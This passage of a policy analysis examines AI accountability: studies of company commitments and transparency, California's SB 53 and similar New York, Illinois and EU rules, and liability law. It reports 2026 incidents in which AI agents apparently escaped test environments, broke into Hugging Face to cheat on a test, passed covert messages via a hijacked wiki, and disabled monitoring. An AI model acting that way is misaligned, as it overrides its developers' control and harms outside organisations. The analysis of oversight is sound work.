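In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company and question, two researchers separately searched documents the company had published by the end of 2024. The company got one point if they found enough evidence that it had kept that part of its promise, and zero otherwise. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest and blamed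 many of the disagreements on the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own and so have little to protect. By contrast, fourteen companies received full marks for the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no such products. A commitment that did not apply to a company could therefore raise or lower its score, depending on how the researchers worded the question.

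A point can also mean little. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-organised consortium, but the researchers found evidence that only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps.

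The study also does not establish what the companies would have done without the commitments. A company that had tested its models before 2023 and kept doing so would score as well as one that started because of its commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and that companies publish a report within six months on how they have met each one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

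*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured openness more broadly, scoring developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to submit transparency reports, gathered the information itself for six of the 13, and discussed the results with companies before finalizing them.

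The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used their models after release.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the team changed the questions and added new companies. The new companies do not explain all of it, since Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, but harder questions might explain much of the rest. The clearest evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing some facts they used to disclose. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

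The earlier rise had a similar weakness. The average rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, largely because the team started asking companies to prepare reports, and the companies disclosed new facts in response. The scores therefore depend partly on how much effort a company puts into answering the index. That effort has some value because it gave the public new information, but it is weak evidence that the company was careful with its models.

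The two studies ranked companies differently because they asked different questions. In the study of White House commitments, the top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and IBM came seventh. In the index, IBM came first because it had published more of the information the index covered, and the five forum members included ended up in the middle. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both studies, so a disagreement between rival teams is unlikely to explain the difference.

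Neither ranking measures safety. A developer could score well by describing a dangerous model in complete detail, or badly by keeping excellent safeguards secret. Outsiders may learn little even from published safety tests. The index found that companies often reported test results without enough detail to repeat the tests, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with them. Without knowing the overlap, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Publishing such results to earn points would be proxy compliance.

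### Contradictory reports and blocked data in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, produces far more documents than any of these schemes. When a platform removes a post or restricts an account, it must usually give the user its reasons and send a record of the decision to a public database. The records include whether the platform used automation.

Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the platforms' grounds for their decisions, the kinds of content, the delays and the use of automation. They also checked the records against the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the records was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies.

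This method avoids the main difficulty in New York, because a researcher doesn't need to know how many companies should have reported. If a platform gives two incompatible figures for the same decisions over the same period, at least one of them is wrong. But a platform that repeats the same false figure in both places will go undetected. The records also can't show whether moderation made users safer, because a platform that removes 10 million posts may be moderating carefully, removing too much or hosting a lot of harmful material.

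To answer such questions, researchers need to see the posts. Besides requiring outside audits, the Act gives qualified researchers access to public data on the largest platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. That December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers. These breaches were easier to discover than a missing bias audit, because researchers know when a platform refuses them access and can report it.

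## The first year of frontier AI transparency and incident reporting laws

The commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their own safety commitments, keep them, and tell the state about the most serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union (EU) has rules for general-purpose models. All four laws rely on developers to notice incidents and describe them honestly. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and California concluded that its law did not require a report.

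### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

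A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. The law lets the company decide what that approach is, including its danger thresholds and safeguards. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach".

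When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A developer that made no such assessment would have nothing to send, although it might be breaking its own framework.

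Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects some employees who report dangers or violations.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

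### What counts as an incident

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

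A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

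The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These thresholds are high. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt.

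### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. But it requires a company's framework to describe its practices "in detail" and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

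New York's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered. If a developer has good reason to believe on 3 March that an incident has occurred but confirms it only on 20 March, its report is due on 6 March in New York but may not be due until 4 April in California.

New York will also require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the developers that file. Outsiders will therefore know which companies accept that the law covers them, something they could not know under New York City's hiring law. The office can write rules that add reporting requirements.

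The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four categories of incident and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, which go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but its rules on frameworks and its requirement to hire outside auditors start a year later.

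The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It does not require 50 victims or a billion dollars of damage. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on reporting, but for the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

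A voluntary code of practice supplements the rules for general-purpose models with reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
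| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same | Same | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days in the voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
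| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks January 2028 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

The EU's maximum fines are much higher than the American ones. A developer with revenue of 20 billion dollars could be fined up to 600 million dollars in the EU.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they exploited a security flaw and were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack.

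KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI then disclosed the incident. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes within days.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by models that have evaded their developer's control, but it also requires dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is injured.

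The fourth category comes closest, because it requires no actual harm. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI itself. But the state would have had to decide that escaping through a security flaw was deceptive, and that the escape showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A stricter regulator might have found both. A developer has to answer the same questions before anyone else knows about an incident, and it has an interest in reading the law narrowly.

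New York and Illinois use the same four categories. If their laws had been in force and their officials had read the categories as California's did, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident to any of the three states. A 72-hour deadline would not have changed this, because it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

Even a reportable incident could have stayed hidden from the public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor can receive the reports, perhaps with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without company names. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but Californians probably learned more about the Hugging Face attack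 from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and the outside investigations that followed than they would have from a confidential report.

The law lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. In this case, the victim noticed the attack before the company that caused it did.

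### The EU's broader duty and its gap

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The EU has a lower threshold for harm, and OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The Act's weakness is that its duties depend on whether a company has put a model on the market.

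According to TNW, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that it never released. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), traces the problem to three definitions in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. If an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory and attacks a European hospital, its developer could argue that the reporting duty had not yet begun. That argument would fail for any model involved that was already on sale, so a developer's duty to report an escape could depend on which of its models took part.

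Lawyers disagree about how large this gap is. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Act's preamble partly supports this. It exempts a company's own model used only for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. An attack on an outside organisation could well affect those rights. But preambles guide the interpretation of EU laws and do not create duties by themselves.

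The code of practice covers more because its commitment on serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, not only after release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the code is voluntary, so a developer that did not sign it could rely on the narrower reading of the Act.

Two later incidents exposed other weaknesses. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and, over two months, written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it, and later filed a report with the Commission. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines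 clearly applied. A more basic problem is that OpenAI's own monitoring had not caught the agents. A company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed, and if its duty to report starts only when it discovers one, it has little reason to look harder.

In the other case, known as the RubyGems incident after a software package repository, OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes the Commission confirming this, and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company.

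### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office can demand information from companies, a power that SB 53 does not provide. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that give incomplete answers. Huxiu reports that on 29 August the Commission confirmed it had sent requests about systemic risk to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. One request concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the other an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations without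 permission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

By late November the Commission had asked for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A good incident report would contain these facts, so the AI Office is using its powers to obtain information that the reporting duty did not produce.

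The answers still come from the companies. Uuk also describes an open letter from three nonprofits, backed by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to gain the ability to check claims about computing power and test results.

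### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026, after the attack, the company asked California to strengthen the law. According to a summary on the website of Cobo, a digital wallet company, OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

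A duty to monitor would address the problem that the wiki incident exposed, because companies would notice more incidents. But unless legislators also lowered the reporting threshold, California law would still allow a developer that detected another attack like the one on Hugging Face to keep it secret.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the decision to settle for a narrow law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his broader bill, SB 1047, a mistake. That bill would have banned some releases, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). An auditor might or might not have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment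 before the models did.

California's attorney general investigated the attack and issued a subpoena, and in November the state sued OpenAI. SB 53 does not itself give any agency the power to inspect a laboratory or demand its records, so investigators had to use other powers. They had a reason to use those powers only because the incident was already public.

### The missing risk tiers

The other main dispute of the law's first year concerned public documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model one of three risk tiers in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

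The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then read the reports OpenAI published with its next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the group found that none of the reports contained a risk tier in any category. In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. If a court agreed and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be 3 million dollars.

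OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. Under that policy it had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI described the newer framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit regulators' requirements.

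This defence is stronger for cyberattacks, where OpenAI did publish an assessment and a court might see the missing tier as a labelling issue. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for that risk, so OpenAI had published no rating for the danger its models had demonstrated in July. SB 53 also requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, not a similar one. These are still allegations by a campaign group, and only the attorney general can bring them to court.

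An earlier dispute ended less clearly. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute was over unclear wording in OpenAI's framework at the time. According to Fortune (2026), the group thinks OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

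### What outsiders can check

The September allegation shows that a duty to keep published promises can raise the chance of detecting some breaches to nearly 100 percent. In New York City, researchers who found no bias audit on an employer's website could not tell whether the employer had broken the law. The Midas Project did not have this problem, because it was public knowledge that OpenAI is a large frontier developer, that it released the three models, and that its framework promised the tiers. A small nonprofit with no access to the company could therefore make a specific accusation within days of Astra's release.

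It is much lower for anything the documents do not reveal. If OpenAI had printed a low risk tier for every model without testing any of them, its reports would have looked complete. That would have been a more serious violation than leaving the tiers out, but only an insider or an investigator could have discovered it. The first year has largely borne out the prediction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

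### The reward for vague promises

A company can also avoid breaking its promises by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that developers can choose their own rules and only have to follow them. A developer that had promised to assess its models "as appropriate" could have released the same three models with the same three reports and faced no accusation.

SB 53 discourages companies from making the promises that are easiest to check. Suppose a rushed release has a one in five chance of making a company miss a specific promise, and outsiders would notice nine misses in ten. At the law's maximum penalty of $1,000,000, making the promise costs the company an expected 0.2 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $180,000 per release. If the promise concerns something inside the laboratory, and outsiders would notice only one miss in 50, the expected cost is $4,000. A vague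 promise costs nothing, because nobody can prove that the company broke it.

SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The wording appears to let a company drop a commitment, release a model, and publish the change afterwards. Until the change was published, outsiders could not tell whether the company had broken the commitment or already withdrawn it.

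However, customers and investors may prefer a developer with clear commitments, and a company that weakens its framework must publicly explain why. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should also make commitments clearer, if the new office enforces it.

### The case for "trust but verify"

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for laws of this kind in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. In their view, early rules may lock in poor policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do. Governments can then verify the companies' claims and write better laws. The idea comes from the report that Bommasani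 and colleagues wrote for California in 2025.

Mandatory transparency, like other required procedures, is attractive because it is flexible. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also concludes that it is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Midas Project's allegation supports part of the argument, because without SB 53 a missing risk tier would have been a broken promise with no legal consequence.

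SB 53 contains few powers to verify what companies claim, although Singer and colleagues describe the approach as one that empowers governments to do so. Stanford Law School's analysis concludes that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions, whereas controlling catastrophic risk would require verified compliance. In the law's hardest test so far, the state relied on OpenAI and outside investigators for the facts.

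Singer and colleagues accept that the law needs more. They recommend that California build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess developers' claims, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and could then improve very quickly. They also identify decisions the state can make in implementing the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

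Some of the people involved had a stake in the subject. Singer also worked on the California report that first proposed the approach. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. Their experience makes the report better informed, but the report is not an independent assessment of the law.

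Regulators would probably need a new definition of a reportable incident to get better information. One option is to make developers report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, regardless of the damage. Victims can often detect this access themselves, as Hugging Face did, so a regulator could compare developers' reports with victims' complaints. Officials would also have to sort through more reports of minor events.

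California is not on course to make this change by itself. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, but not to the definition of "critical safety incident". The department must also consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

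## Liability for AI harm in legislatures and courts

California's reporting law did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so the state sued OpenAI under much older laws. A lawsuit can punish conduct that no inspector saw, but someone still has to prove what happened. Legislators in Europe and America have argued for years about how much the person harmed should have to prove.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

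In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue under national rules on fault. Under those rules, a patient injured by a drug dose that an AI system recommended normally has to prove that the developer was careless, that the carelessness led the system to recommend that dose, and that the dose caused the injury. Medical records may establish the last point, but the first two depend on how the developer built and tested the system.

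The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. The patient would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and show that the claim was plausible. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care.

The directive also contained a presumption of causation. Once the patient had established the developer's fault and shown that the recommended dose caused the injury, the court would have presumed that the fault led to the recommendation, as long as this was reasonably likely. The developer could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, including most general chatbots, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the patient to prove that the fault led to the recommendation.

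In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and new rules on defective products made the directive unnecessary. But the product rules do not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the withdrawal removed a possible way for job applicants wrongly rejected by hiring software to obtain evidence.

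### The new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) takes a different approach, because the injured patient does not have to prove carelessness at all. It confirms that software, including AI, is a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. Courts can order disclosure once the claim is plausible, and they must presume a defect if:

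1. the company fails to disclose the evidence;
2. the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
3. an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. When technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

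Under the first presumption, a company's silence counts against it, as in the theory of unravelling, except that a judge draws the conclusion instead of a customer. The patient must still make the claim plausible before seeing the company's evidence, so the trap that Cen and colleagues describe is smaller but remains.

The directive is less useful against the dangers that frontier AI laws address. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it because it is a company. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, which might protect a company whose unreleased research model escaped. The AI Act's reporting duties may have the same gap.

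The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put them into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Germany has to abolish its limit of 85 million euros on a producer's liability for injuries from the same defect. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured patient would have to rely on the old law. Judges can interpret that law in the light of the directive only as far as the law's wording allows.

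### What California dropped

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. To judge this, courts could have considered how good a developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' plans. Annual outside audits would have supplied some of the evidence. The bill would also have let courts disregard corporate structures designed to avoid liability.

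If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took 1 billion dollars of computing power, the first penalty could have reached 100 million dollars, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. In the earlier example of a skipped test with a 2 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would have been 2 million dollars. The company would still have saved more than that by skipping the test, although the bill would have allowed damages on top of the penalty.

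Pho notes that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the state bill. Its successor, SB 53, kept the requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the audits and the larger penalties. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 further after the technology industry lobbied them.

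Under another California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

### Bills that widen liability and bills that limit it

| Measure | Effect on someone harmed by AI |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill, 2025) | Treats AI systems as products, so the claimant need not first win an argument about whether software counts as one |
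| RISE Act (federal bill, 2025) | Blocks many claims against a developer when a professional, such as a doctor, used its system to serve a client, provided the developer has published specified documents |
| California's SB 813 (as introduced, 2025) | Gives developers certified by an approved private body a defence against claims for injury and property damage |
| Texas's AI law (in force since January 2026) | Gives individuals no right to sue under it, and protects companies from state penalties for some violations they discover themselves, for example through adversarial testing |

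Neither federal bill had become law by November 2026. That month, Swenson (2026) wrote in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI, but that this might change after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

Supporters of liability shields argue that developers need to know in advance what the law requires, because "reasonable care" is vague and jurors who know that a disaster happened may wrongly conclude that any sensible company would have foreseen it. Legislators can also offer a shield in exchange for disclosure. Under the RISE Act, a developer would have to publish its model's specifications and known ways of failing, and would lose its immunity if it did not keep them up to date. It would remain liable for recklessness and deliberate misconduct.

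The main danger of a shield is that it rewards proxy compliance. In the earlier liability example, a precaution costing 50 million dollars cut expected damages from 200 million to 100 million. If the developer could get full immunity by publishing some documents, its expected damages would be zero with or without the precaution, so it would have no financial reason to take it. Victims would bear the whole loss. If a certifier grants the immunity and developers choose and pay the certifier, the scheme resembles the pollution audits in Gujarat.

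A weaker shield would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let claimants rebut that presumption. Whether such a shield is safe depends on how much claimants can find out. Suppose they succeed in three-quarters of cases against a developer that skipped the precaution and a quarter of cases against one that took it. Expected damages are then $150 million without the precaution and $25 million with it, so taking it saves $125 million, which is more than it costs. But if claimants have so little evidence that they succeed a quarter of the time in both cases, the precaution saves only $25 million, which is less than it costs, and the developer skips it.

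Liability shields are easiest to defend for well-understood products whose safety an outsider can test against a good standard. They are hard to defend for frontier models because nobody yet knows which practices prevent the worst harms.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with public rights. Neither claim has SB 53's high threshold for harm.

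The attack is easy to trace to OpenAI because the company announced it, but the state will find it harder to prove that OpenAI knew about the danger and misled people about it. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

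California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Smalley reports that, according to the state, the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew about and sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Even a state with subpoena power may therefore have to sue to learn what happened inside an AI lab.

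Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as later OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such reports in court may discourage other developers from writing them, but ignoring them would let a company avoid responsibility for a danger by disclosing it.

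California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay people who lost money, and give up profits from the practices. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could instead count each person misled by the company's statements as a violation, and the total could be enormous. Any changes the court orders in OpenAI's practices could matter more than either total.

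OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. The case has only just begun, and no court has tested the allegations.

### An attempt to stop development

Four days earlier, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models. Their suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing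 superintelligence, letting AI improve itself, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

An order of this kind would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it would take effect before a disaster instead of requiring payment afterwards. Unlike the state, however, a private party can use this law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the nonprofits would still need to show that the companies' conduct caused the diversion.

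Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on evidence that was already public. It quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe and cites press reports of AI agents that entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. These facts help to show that the five companies knew of the risk, but they do not establish that developing any particular model is illegal or that the companies are equally at fault. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by 13 November.

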